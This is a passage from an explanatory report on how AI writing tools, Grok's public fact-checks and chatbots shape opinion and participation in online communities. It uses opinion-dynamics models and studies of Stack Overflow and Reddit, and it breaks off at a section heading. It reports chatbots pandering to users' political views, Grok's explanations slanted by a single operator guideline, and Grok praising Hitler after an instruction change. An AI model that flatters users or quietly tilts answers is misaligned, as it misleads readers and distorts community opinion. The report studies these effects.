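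If a tool exaggerates both camps equally, the average opinion in a forum's posts stays the same, but members look more divided than they are. Abdulhai and colleagues found something closer to the opposite. When 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, those who let an AI write much of the essay were nearly 70% more likely to end up neutral. Participants chose how much to use the AI, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions from the start. The two studies also gave the AI different tasks. Röttger's writers always gave it a position to express, whereas a person who gives it only the question may well get an essay that covers both sides.

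There is also some evidence from a real community. An analysis cited by Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI had written or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. These reviews scored papers a full point higher on average and put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research. Review scores help decide which papers the field reads. Reviewers chose whether to use AI, so the differences between reviews may come partly from who used it.

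### The AI as an unseen neighbour

An edit that moves one post by three points hardly matters by itself. It could matter more if other members read the post, shift slightly, and then write posts of their own that go through the same tool. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this by extending the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a mathematical model from 1990 in which people partly keep their original opinion and partly adopt the opinions around them. In each round, every member's opinion changes by this rule:

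xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ × xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) × Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ × f(xⱼ(t))

The edit is the function f, which in its simplest version is:

f(x) = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

The symbols have the following meanings:

- xᵢ(t) is the opinion of member i after t rounds, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and xᵢ(0) is the member's original, or innate, opinion.
- λᵢ is the member's stubbornness, meaning the weight they keep on their original opinion. (In the model by Ye and colleagues, λ had the reverse meaning, openness to influence.)
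- Wᵢⱼ is the share of member i's attention that goes to member j. Each member's shares add up to 1, and Σⱼ means adding up over all the members j.
- f(xⱼ(t)) is the opinion that readers find in member j's post after the AI has edited it.
- m is the fraction of the writer's opinion that survives the edit.
- ν is the opinion towards which the edit pulls the rest. A post that already expresses ν comes out unchanged.

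Putting the second formula into the first splits a member's new opinion into three parts:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × m × neighbours' average opinion + (1 − λ) × (1 − m) × ν

The third part of the formula is the same in every round. It has the same effect as an extra neighbour for each member would have if that neighbour always expressed the opinion ν. Members can't see this neighbour, because its opinion reaches them inside other people's posts.

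Suppose everybody on a forum starts with an opinion of 0.5 and has a stubbornness of 0.2. The tool edits each post to express a weighted average, with a weight of 0.9 on the writer's opinion and 0.1 on a target of 0.8. The first edited post then expresses 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, so one edit adds 0.03. After reading such posts, each member moves to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524. In the next round, members write from an opinion of 0.524, and the tool again pulls their posts towards 0.8.

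| Round | What members think | What their edited posts express |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.530 |
| 1 | 0.524 | 0.552 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.567 |
| 3 | 0.554 | 0.578 |
| 10 | 0.583 | 0.604 |
| Equilibrium | 0.586 | 0.607 |

At equilibrium, where opinions stop changing, members have moved by 0.086, nearly three times the effect of one edit. In the three-part formula, a member's new opinion is a weighted average of their original view (0.2), their neighbours' opinions (0.72) and the opinion of the unseen neighbour, the tool (0.08). Because the neighbours in this group all think alike, they only pass on a mixture of the other two influences. The final opinion is therefore an average of the original view, 0.5, and the tool's, 0.8, with weights of 0.2 and 0.08, which gives the tool two-sevenths of the total influence.

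Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the same multiple applies to the average opinion of a group whose members disagree, provided that all members are equally stubborn and receive the same total attention. If the ten cyclists met these conditions, their average would also rise from 50 to about 58.6 on the 100-point scale.

The result depends heavily on how stubborn the members are. If they had a stubbornness of 0.5, the average would rise by only 0.027, slightly less than the effect of a single edit. In general, the group amplifies the tool's bias only if m × (1 − λ) is greater than λ. Regulars in a long-running dispute are probably too stubborn to meet this condition.

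### When only some members use the tool

The formulas assume that everyone uses the tool for every post. To relax this assumption, Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated a network of about 80,000 Twitter users with 1.7 million follower connections. Some users, chosen at random, had all their posts edited, and the rest had none edited. The simulation used the shifts the researchers had measured in Gemma's edits instead of the simple formula.

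In the simulation on abortion, the average opinion started on the "against" side and stayed there without the AI writing tool. As more people used the tool, the average moved further towards "in favour". With 60% of people using it, the shift was up to 8.9 times the average effect of one edit. The shift was greatest when the population was almost evenly split and the tool favoured the slightly smaller side. Results were similar on networks from Facebook and Google Plus.

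A ratio of 8.9 does not by itself mean that opinions moved far. When the tool pushes some posts up and others down, the average effect of one edit can be small, and even a modest final shift is then many times larger than that average.

The uniform forum gives a clearer idea of how much partial use matters. If each member reads edited and unedited posts in proportion to the number of people who use the tool, the final averages are:

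| Share of members who use the tool | Final average opinion | Shift from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.586 | 0.086 |
| 60% | 0.558 | 0.058 |
| 30% | 0.532 | 0.032 |
| 10% | 0.512 | 0.012 |

When 60% of members use the tool, opinion on the forum still moves by about two-thirds of the full shift. Members who don't use the tool move as far as those who do, because they read the same posts. The table assumes that users and non-users are equally influential. If only 10% of members used the tool, but they were the few whom everyone reads, the effect could be much larger.

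LinkedIn shows how hard it is to estimate the share in practice. For more than two years, the site offered an AI tool for improving members' posts, but it was less popular than chief executive Ryan Roslansky had expected, according to Entrepreneur. Yet Tubefilter (2026) reports an estimate by Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, that AI wrote 41% of LinkedIn's long posts and 30% of its comments from April to June 2026. If that estimate is roughly right, many members used other tools, and the number of people who use a forum's own AI tool is a poor measure of how much AI writing the forum contains.

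### Do readers discount edited posts?

The mathematical model also assumes that an edited post influences readers as much as an unedited one. Roslansky thought that members avoided LinkedIn's tool partly because others might call them out for posting AI writing, and some readers do object to it. More than a million people have clicked the site's "seems like AI slop" button (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). In July, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company was also replacing its post improver with a proofreading feature meant to preserve the writer's voice. Abdulhai and colleagues' tests of grammar corrections suggest that such a feature would need careful checking.

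Readers can discount AI writing only if they recognise it. When Röttger and colleagues showed political paragraphs to 7,996 people without mentioning AI, the AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points further than paragraphs people had written alone. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had most changed readers' impression of the writer, and there was no clear advantage where it had changed that impression little. In a separate game, readers also entrusted slightly more real money to the AI-assisted writers. So the posts that most distort a member's opinion may also be the most persuasive, if readers don't notice the AI.

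If readers discounted edited posts, the effect would weaken but not disappear. When 60% of the members on the uniform forum use the tool, giving edited posts half the weight of other posts would reduce the final shift from 0.058 to 0.044. Giving them twice the weight would increase it to about 0.069.

Another assumption is that the tool's bias never changes, but a developer can replace the language model or its instructions at any time. For example, the audit by Tsirtsis and colleagues of X's "Explain this post" feature traced a slant on abortion to a single line of instructions. A tool that keeps learning from members' posts would change along with them, and other mathematical models describe that case. Switching to a different product might not cancel the bias, though. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, no two of the three AI models significantly distorted readers' impressions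 in opposite directions.

The mathematical model may understate the danger because, in the model, an edit changes what readers see but not what the writer thinks. In the autocomplete experiments, writers' own opinions shifted. Approving an edit to a finished draft may affect a writer less than composing a post alongside slanted suggestions, but these experiments did not compare the two. The model may also overstate the danger, since members rarely discuss one question for ten rounds with the same tool, and newcomers keep arriving with opinions that the tool has not yet affected.

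Edited posts can also make an unbiased community answering system misreport members' opinions. In the worked example, members' opinions end up at 0.586, but their posts express 0.607. Even a perfect summary of those posts would overstate members' support, and no one could detect the difference from the archive alone.

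## Grok answering questions in public on X

On X (formerly Twitter), users can ask Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, whether a post is true. Grok draws partly on what people post on X and replies in the thread, where others can read the answer. In these respects it works much like a community answering system, but on a far larger scale. In an experiment, AI fact-checks of this kind changed people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. Most of Grok's replies on X get only a few dozen views, and no study has measured whether they change readers' opinions.

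### From a question to a public reply

A user asks Grok a question by including "@grok" in a reply to a post, and Grok posts its answer underneath. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025, the first months of the feature. About 80% of the questions were replies to something already in a thread. In 37% of the questions, the largest group, users asked for information, such as who was in a picture. In another 18% they asked Grok to check a claim, and in 12.5% they asked it to take part in a debate, for instance by saying who was right.

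Grok draws on its training and can also search X and the wider web. Searching helps it answer questions about recent events, but the posts it finds may be wrong. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, fake footage of strikes and recycled clips from other wars spread online. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok's trouble checking claims during that time.

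Readers often can't tell where an answer comes from. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) collected 47,899 requests to verify posts from January and February 2026. Half of Grok's answers arrived within 59 seconds. Only 30% linked to or named a source, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 10% gave a verdict without evidence. The AISafety.info chatbot, by contrast, puts a citation beside each claim.

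Wack and Warren had an AI model classify requests to Grok, and it labelled 24% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tag Grok to mock the person who wrote the post. They presumably already have an opinion and want other readers to see Grok support it, which isn't possible with a private chatbot.

### More than a million fact-checks

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted English-language fact-check requests to Grok and to the bot that Perplexity, another AI company, runs on X. The count differs between versions of the paper. An early version estimated almost 1.4 million requests, according to Indicator, and the February 2026 version counted 1,671,841. The latest version, from September 2026, has two more authors and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*. According to Wack and Warren, it counts 1,555,275 requests between February and September 2025.

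The comparison with professional fact-checkers has changed too:

| Version | Posts in the comparison | Grok's agreement with fact-checkers | Fact-checkers' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 100 | 54.5% | 64.0% |
| September 2026 | 188 | 57.9% | 59.3% |

In February, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker significantly less often than a second professional would have. In the latest version, the gap is only 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance with 188 posts. But the professionals disagreed with each other on about two posts in five, so matching their rate of agreement is a modest standard. The latest figure is also for Grok 3, which xAI has since replaced.

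The remaining results come from the February version. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. Members of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning accounts, as professional fact-checkers and groups of ordinary people had done in earlier research.

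Renault and colleagues then ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When told which bot had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's.

Readers on X always see Grok's name, so the result with the name disclosed applies better there. It suggests that the same correction could shift the opinions of one party's supporters more than the other's.

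Whether an AI wrote the answer seems to matter less. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury (2024) ran three experiments with 3,978 people. Fact-checks still helped participants tell true claims from false ones when they knew that AI had been involved. The trouble with Grok may be its association with Musk, although the experiment did not test that explanation. A forum's system could have a similar problem if members saw it as one faction's project.

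### How many people see the answers

In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median Grok reply had 44 impressions (appearances on a screen), some of which probably came from the person who had asked. It had no likes, reposts or replies.

About 77% of the users in the sample asked Grok only one question. Repeated use is probably more common than this, because the researchers drew replies at random and would have missed many of these users' other questions.

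The median also doesn't reflect the few replies that reach large audiences or the high total number of replies. If each of the 1,555,275 requests had produced a reply with 44 impressions, the replies would have received about 68 million impressions in total. Those impressions would be spread over a huge number of unrelated claims, so they could shift opinion on one question only if many answers leaned the same way on it.

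The figures for X may not apply to a small forum. A popular post on X can attract thousands of replies, so readers can easily miss Grok's. In a forum thread with fifteen replies, most people who open the thread will probably see the system's answer.

X users can also check posts through Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes about posts they consider misleading and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note only if people who usually rate notes differently agree that it is helpful. A displayed note reaches more people than a Grok reply because it appears on the post itself, where everyone who sees the post can read it.

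Few of the posts that people ask Grok about get a Community Note. Bobek and colleagues found that volunteers had written notes on 4.9% of the 69,157 posts in their sample, and fewer than a fifth of those notes qualified for display. Posts that users had asked Grok to verify were more likely to have a note, but only 2.2% of them had one on display. Among posts with a displayed note, the median time until the first one appeared was 21 hours, and in 86% of cases somebody had asked Grok before then.

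Wack and Warren's newer sample contains only requests for verification, and X still displayed Community Notes on just 3.3% of the questioned posts. Grok can also confirm that a post is accurate, which displayed notes never do. When it gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% of the questioned posts as true. Most questioned posts therefore had a quick answer from Grok that anyone who opened the thread could read, but no note reflecting the slower judgement of many people.

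Grok may also be reducing participation in Community Notes. According to Indicator, a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project participation without it. In the three months after the launch, volunteers wrote and rated fewer notes than projected. This is weak evidence, because the projection used only three months of data and other changes on X could have had the same effect. Bobek and colleagues found no clear link between the number of questions users asked Grok about a post and the post's chance of getting a displayed note, but they compared individual posts, so they could not have detected a decline across X.

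If members stop writing Community Notes because Grok has already answered, a single model's output replaces a check that requires agreement between people with different views. Any bias in that model is then less likely to be corrected.

### One guideline in "Explain this post"

X also uses Grok for "Explain this post", a feature that gives users context about other people's posts. The user doesn't write a question, and X instructs Grok on what a good explanation contains. X has published these instructions, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could test the instructions' effect in the same paper that examined AI editing and modelled its spread through a network.

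The researchers used 78 posts about abortion from 2016 that were still online, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. They gave Grok 4.1 Fast the address of each post with X's instructions and let it search X and the web. Grok responded to each post five times, making three one-sentence claims per response. Another model, GPT-5.4, labelled each of the 1,170 claims as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

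For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's side and 4% opposed it. In a statistical model that allowed for repeated responses to the same post, pro-life posts got supporting claims 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice posts did (95% interval 9 to 38), and opposing claims 4 points less often (1 to 8).

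If 59% of the claims about pro-life posts were supportive, 24 points more than for pro-choice posts, a person who opened equal numbers of both would read about 35 pro-life and 20 pro-choice claims in every hundred, and the rest would be neutral.

To find the cause, the researchers removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The first, a request for context and backstory, increased the share of neutral claims, while the fourth, a request for scientific studies, reduced it. The third is to "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", where "based" is internet slang for speaking one's mind regardless of who objects. Adding this guideline to the other three produced many more pro-life claims and fewer of both other kinds. It accounted for about 20 of the 24 points, and without it neither difference was statistically significant.

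The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and whoever wrote it may have wanted less predictable answers on every subject without knowing how it would affect this one. We also don't know whether the pro-life claims were false, because the researchers measured which side each claim took and did not check its accuracy. Most of the difference disappeared when they removed the guideline and kept the same posts. The pro-life posts in the sample may have been easier to support with facts, but that would not explain this change.

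The audit covers a single topic and old posts, and an AI model did the labelling. The researchers ran the published instructions themselves instead of collecting explanations from X, and they did not examine whether any reader's opinion changed. The audit is still strong evidence of how a line of instructions can affect a system's answers, because the researchers changed only that line.

The chance effects of retrieval described earlier vary from question to question, but an operator's instruction goes into every request, so it can bias thousands of answers in the same direction. If the cycling forum told its system to challenge official claims, answers about the High Street might regularly cast doubt on the council's accident figures. Members would see the answers but not the instruction, unless the forum published it.

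A stronger instruction can fail obviously. In 2025, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims and to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and the company withdrew many of the changes, according to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*. The slant on abortion was much harder to see, because a user who read one explanation with three plausible claims would have had no reason to suspect it.

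It is less clear how far an owner can move a model's overall politics. Asimov's Addendum's *Differentiation and personality in AI models* describes Grok's answers shifting towards Musk's posts after he objected to its left-leaning test results. According to The Argument, he has had little success; it cites one analysis in which Grok 4 still scored slightly further left than Claude. Overall scores can hide a lean on a particular topic, so a model could score left of centre on a political test and still give pro-life explanations under one guideline.

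### Shared facts or a bot for each side?

The journalist Dylan Matthews thinks systems like Grok will make people's views of reality more alike. In *Pro-social media*, he describes an argument on X about Renee Good, a driver whom an immigration agent shot and killed in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok whether a video showed her trying to run the agent over. Grok, though built by Musk's company, answered that she was not, which displeased many conservatives in the thread.

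Matthews gives two reasons to expect more of this. Companies train their models on much the same text, and a model treats people alike until they tell it something about themselves. He compares language models to American television news when three networks dominated it, and contrasts them with social media, which show each user something different. He doesn't assume the shared view will be right. Television news kept to a narrow range of opinion, and CBS dismissed a reporter in 1961 for supporting civil rights activists.

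In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (dated 3 March 2026 by Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media shifted power from experts to the public and that language models move some of it back. He calls them a "technocratising force", as quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026). Williams accepts that experts are often wrong and that society might end up with a narrower range of ideas, the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya reports.

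Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warns that trust in AI could split along party lines, because conservatives consider mainstream chatbots biased and liberals worry about the ties between technology executives and the government. The paper *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* notes this warning. There are already signs of such a split. One critic told Fox News that Grok lets users see its sources while the rest of the industry "remains a black box". But in the public replies that Wack and Warren studied, Grok usually named no source.

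Matthews's argument requires different bots to give similar answers, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the February version of Renault and colleagues' paper, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other false, and the remaining third were milder disagreements. Wack and Warren later gave Perplexity's model a sample of posts on which Grok had reached a clear verdict, and it agreed with about four in five of the verdicts that it could assess. The two results are compatible, since leaving out the milder disagreements in the first study also gives an agreement rate of 79%. Two people who ask different bots will therefore seldom get opposite verdicts, but it will happen often enough to prolong an argument.

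Republicans tend to ask Grok and Democrats tend to ask Perplexity. The mix of users on X can't explain this difference, because both bots answer there. But neither party has so far found a bot that favours it. Even Grok rates Republican posts as inaccurate more often than Democratic ones.

Long conversations are a greater problem for Matthews, who names sycophancy as his main doubt. *AI Pandering* tested chatbots with simulated liberal and conservative users. The chatbots moved towards endorsing the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations and recommended different news sources to each side. The main analysis used ChatGPT, and the researchers repeated it with Grok. But another analysis, extracted in The Living Library, found that chatbots directed strong partisans away from extreme beliefs on average, even when the chatbots had information about the users' politics. Both findings can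 be true if a chatbot moves towards a user's position but remains more moderate than the user.

Grok's public replies should be less tailored to the user's views than its answers in private conversations. A user who tags Grok and types "is this true?" reveals little, and opponents in the thread read the same answer. But in "Explain this post" responses, Grok's claims supported the post far more often than they opposed it, whichever side the post took. Someone who mostly reads pro-choice posts would therefore get mostly neutral and pro-choice context, while someone who mostly reads pro-life posts would get mostly pro-life context, even if Grok had no information about either reader.

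So far there is little sign that the political views people post are converging. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analysed millions of comments from Reddit's largest political forum. After ChatGPT's release, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative, although the emotional divide between them eased. Posts may differ from private opinions, and ChatGPT was not answering questions inside the forum as Grok does on X. Still, the result is evidence against the prediction that people will agree more once they have access to the same chatbot.

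Both sides of the dispute could be right about different parts of the process, because a system can give everyone the same answer but only some people may believe it. Suppose all ten members of the cycling forum read an answer at 80 on the scale, strongly in favour of closing the High Street, and each member who trusts the system moves one fifth of the way towards it. If all ten trust it, they end up closer together. If only the five most favourable members trust it, the group ends up further apart, and the mean distance from the average rises from 16 to 17.4.

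## Question-and-answer forums after ChatGPT

When Grok replies on X, other people in the thread can read the answer and object to it, but only the person who asked sees a private answer from ChatGPT or from a forum's own system. If members ask a system instead of each other, the community may challenge fewer answers in public, and its archive may gain fewer independent views. Activity on Stack Overflow, the largest question-and-answer site for programmers, fell sharply after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Reddit's advice communities show no such decline. The studies of both sites counted posts, so they can't show whether anyone's opinions narrowed.

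### What a public question adds

A question on Stack Overflow can draw several answers. Users vote on them and argue about their merits in comments, and the thread stays online for the next person with the same problem.

Suppose a member of the cycling forum asks whether street closures have hurt shops in other towns. One member cites a survey, another replies that the survey left out the smallest shops, and a dozen people read both posts. If the member asks the forum's system instead, the answer may cite the survey, but the second member never sees the answer and can't object. The forum also gains no new thread, so the system's next answer to that question will draw on the same posts.

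### The fall on Stack Overflow

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow's weekly posts with those on four similar sites between January 2022 and May 2023. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, and most of their users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Subtracting the change on these sites from the change on Stack Overflow removes whatever affected all of them, such as holidays.

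By the end of April 2023, Stack Overflow had about 25% fewer posts than the comparison with other sites implied. The gap averaged 15% over the first six months because people took up ChatGPT gradually. Stack Overflow's weekly posts had been falling by roughly 7,000 a year for years, but they then fell by about 20,000 in half a year. The researchers treat 25% as a minimum because some users of the other sites must have found ways to use ChatGPT too.

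The share of posts with negative scores barely changed, so the decline was not limited to bad posts. Experienced users, who are probably the most able to spot a mistake, cut back mainly on answering. But *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024), which compared each topic with the same topic a year earlier, found that newer users were the most likely to leave. This disagreement remains unresolved. It matters because a forum gets fewer questions when newcomers leave, but also fewer corrections when experienced members do. Burtch and colleagues also estimated that daily visits fell by about 12%, so fewer people were reading the arguments that remained.

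The decline has since gone much further. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, analysed more than two million questions about 30 programming languages. By November 2025, the number of questions was about 80% below the pre-ChatGPT trend. Users asked only 1,442 questions in July 2026, 99.3% fewer than at the site's peak in 2014, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. Neither figure comes from a comparison with other sites, so both may partly reflect other reasons people left.

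Easy questions declined the most. Han and colleagues used a language model to rate the difficulty of a sample of questions about Python, a popular programming language. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 7%, and advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The loss of easier questions was concentrated in subjects with many earlier posts, which had given language models plenty of training text. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a similar pattern in research by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, where posts on existing topics fell by 13.4% while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%.

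An easy programming question usually has a settled answer, so losing it removes little debate. On other forums, though, the subject with the most posts may be the one members disagree about most. The cycling forum could have hundreds of posts on the High Street because members never settled the argument, and those posts would make it easy for a system to write a fluent answer.

### No decline on Reddit

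In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) studied 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical information, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport. They compared these with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting, where most posts are projects, photos and chat that a language model can't easily replace. They mainly compared December 2021 through May 2022 with the same months a year later, after ChatGPT's release.

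Posts in the information communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%, so there may have been no change or a small decline. But the interval rules out the 8.3% fall that Gao and Hahn (2025) reported for 17 Reddit advice communities.

Ibrahim and Zaki also ran their analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had any effect. For the information communities, the average result at those dates was close to zero, as expected. The earlier dates also showed that posts in six communities where people ask questions out of curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, had been falling relative to the hobby communities for at least five years before ChatGPT's release. They fell by 18% after the release, which is about the same rate as before, so the drop is not strong evidence that people had switched to the chatbot.

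A steady number of posts could hide a decline in human posting if AI wrote many of the new ones. The researchers used detection software that scores how machine-like a text is, and estimated that the share of AI-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in the information communities than in the hobby ones. An 8.3% decline would become possible again only if this difference reached 5.1 points. The margin of error on some of the estimates extends past 5.1, so the test doesn't rule out a decline of that size. Replies showed no extra increase in AI writing, but the software could not reliably recognise replies by some of the models tested.

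ChatGPT had far fewer users in early 2023 than it has now, so a decline in posts could have come later. In a second comparison, of 2024–25 with 2021–22, posts in the information communities were up 24% relative to the hobby communities. Ibrahim and Zaki don't attribute the rise to ChatGPT, because Google had meanwhile signed a licensing deal with Reddit and introduced AI Overviews. Still, the rise makes a large late decline seem unlikely.

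### Why the two sites differ

| Study | What it counted | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Stack Overflow posts | Four similar sites | 25% fall within six months |
| Burtch and colleagues | Stack Overflow questions | Same topics a year earlier | Marked fall |
| Burtch and colleagues | Posts in Reddit programming communities | Same communities a year earlier | No detectable fall |
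| Han and colleagues | Stack Overflow questions | The site's own earlier trend | 80% fall within three years |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | Posts in Reddit information communities | Reddit hobby communities | 5.1% rise, possibly no change |

The 25% fall and the 5.1% rise both cover roughly the first six months after ChatGPT's release, so timing can't explain the contrast. Subject matter can't explain all of it either, because Burtch and colleagues found no decline in Reddit communities on the same programming topics.

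They credit Reddit's "social fabric", meaning the bonds between its members. People go to Stack Overflow for a solution, which a chatbot can supply, whereas people on Reddit also want to talk to each other. Ibrahim and Zaki mention Stack Overflow's stricter rules about what users may post as another possible reason. Users who fear that moderators will reject a question can ask a chatbot instead.

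The studies' methods may explain some of the difference. A comparison with other websites can't separate ChatGPT's effect from anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow. Ibrahim and Zaki found that different types of Reddit community were drifting apart before ChatGPT existed, at rates comparable to the effects other researchers had reported. But slow drift doesn't explain well a decline that steepened within about two months of ChatGPT's release and has since almost emptied the site. Stack Overflow probably lost many questions to AI, though the exact share is uncertain.

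Programmers can often test an answer by running the code, so they may find a mistake even if no other user points it out, but a cyclist who reads that closures are good for shops has no comparable test. Public objections therefore matter more on a forum about disputed questions. However, such a forum is also more like Reddit, where the best evidence shows no loss of posts.

All of this concerns an outside chatbot that competes with the community. A forum's own system could replace more questions, since members would find it where they would otherwise post, but it could also lead people into the threads. The closest evidence comes from Google's AI Overviews, which draw on Reddit's posts but leave out its sexually explicit communities. According to Ibrahim and Zaki, *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) found that the overviews raised daily comments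 by 12% in the communities Google covers and had no detectable effect on posts. Some of those comments may have come from people who found Reddit through Google. Reddit's own system, Reddit Answers, would bring in fewer newcomers, because most of its users are presumably on the site already.

### Banning AI-written answers

Some communities responded to ChatGPT by banning members from posting its answers. Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, has nearly 180 communities on subjects from physics to cooking, and 18 of them had announced a ban by April 2023. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, matched 15 of these with 85 similar communities that had no ban and followed both groups for the four months after ChatGPT's release.

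The number of questions rose by 13% after a ban, and the number of answers per question stayed the same. But the share of questions with an accepted answer (one the asker has marked as satisfactory) within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points from about 17%, a drop of roughly a fifth.

Both changes came from communities outside science and technology, where questions rose by about a quarter and the share with a fast accepted answer fell by 6.7 percentage points. Science and technology communities showed no significant change. With a second statistical method, designed for policies that start at different times, the results for communities outside science and technology were still significant, but the results for all communities together were not.

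To learn why a ban would affect asking and answering in opposite ways, the researchers had two people rate ChatGPT's answers to 1,612 questions from across the network. Questions increased only in the communities where ChatGPT had done worse, presumably because a human answer was worth more there. Fast solutions declined only where ChatGPT had done better, which suggests that members had been using it to save time.

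Outside science and technology, questions and answers also became longer and more subjective after a ban. Some of the delay may therefore come from people asking harder questions. A detector had flagged only 3.6% of answers across all the communities as AI-written. Even if it missed many, a ban can't have removed much of what people were reading, so the expectation of a human reply may have mattered more than the missing AI text.

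Programming communities may respond differently. Ma and colleagues cite a working paper by Wang and Zheng (2024), which found that, in a sample dominated by Stack Overflow, questions and answers both declined after a ban.

A ban covers only what members post, so they can still ask ChatGPT in private. A forum could also run an answering system on a separate page and keep its output out of the threads. The Stack Exchange results suggest that such a system might encourage members to ask each other about matters of judgement. More subjective questions could reveal more disagreement, but Ma and colleagues did not measure whether the people answering disagreed.

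### From fewer exchanges to narrower opinions

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that language models favour established views and reduce people's need to search, so relying on them could narrow what people explore, but they do not test this. *Coding Alone?* (2026), a study of the software site GitHub, found that programmers' public exchanges had weakened relative to the amount of work they produced. Contact with new people and other projects declined more moderately. Such contact is more relevant to opinions because it exposes people to unfamiliar views, but the study did not measure people's views.

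However, one experiment that did measure the variety of what people wrote found more variety when AI took part. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) compared online discussions with and without AI agents. The human posts' average similarity in meaning was 0.40 without AI and 0.30 or 0.31 with it. But the agents joined these discussions and did not replace them. Posts can also differ because people bring up different subjects, even if they all agree.

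A more direct test would be to count how many answers draw a dissenting reply before and after a forum introduces a system. The share of answers that draw dissent could mislead on its own, because it depends on which questions people stop posting there. Suppose the cycling forum gets 100 questions a month, half routine and half disputed, and each gets one answer. Dissenting replies follow 2 of the 50 answers to routine questions and 20 of the 50 answers to disputed ones.

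| Situation | Public answers | Answers that draw dissent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system | 100 | 22 | 22% |
| 25 routine questions move to the system | 75 | 21 | 28% |
| 25 disputed questions move to the system | 75 | 12 | 16% |

If the forum loses a quarter of its questions and the lost questions are routine, nearly all the disagreement remains, and a larger share of answers draw dissent. If the lost questions are disputed, nearly half the disagreement disappears. The pattern on Stack Overflow resembles the first case, but nobody has counted the dissenting replies.

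Researchers could do much of this with existing data. Stack Exchange publishes its posts with dates and subject tags. A language model could label which replies disagree with an answer, and people could check a sample of the labels. Researchers could then compare similar questions from before and after ChatGPT's release, or from before and after a ban. They could also count how many different people answer each kind of question.

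To connect any of this to opinions, researchers would need to introduce a system in randomly chosen forums and track members' private opinions for about a year. If dissenting replies declined in the forums with the system and members' private opinions also became less varied, the link would be much more believable. If dissenting replies declined but private opinions stayed as varied as before, members might be encountering opposing views elsewhere.

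## The lock-in hypothesis: beliefs learned from users and returned to them

When members repeat a system's answers in posts that it later learns from, they create a feedback loop. If they also ask each other fewer questions, as happened on Stack Overflow, the repeated answers will make up a larger share of the archive.

The loop could end in lock-in, a state in which one belief dominates a group and contrary evidence no longer dislodges it. In laboratory experiments, a single pass through such a loop magnified a slight bias. In a mathematical model, repeated passes can make a group permanently overconfident in a wrong answer if the members and the AI trust each other enough. The evidence that this is happening to real users is weak.

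### How a slight bias grew

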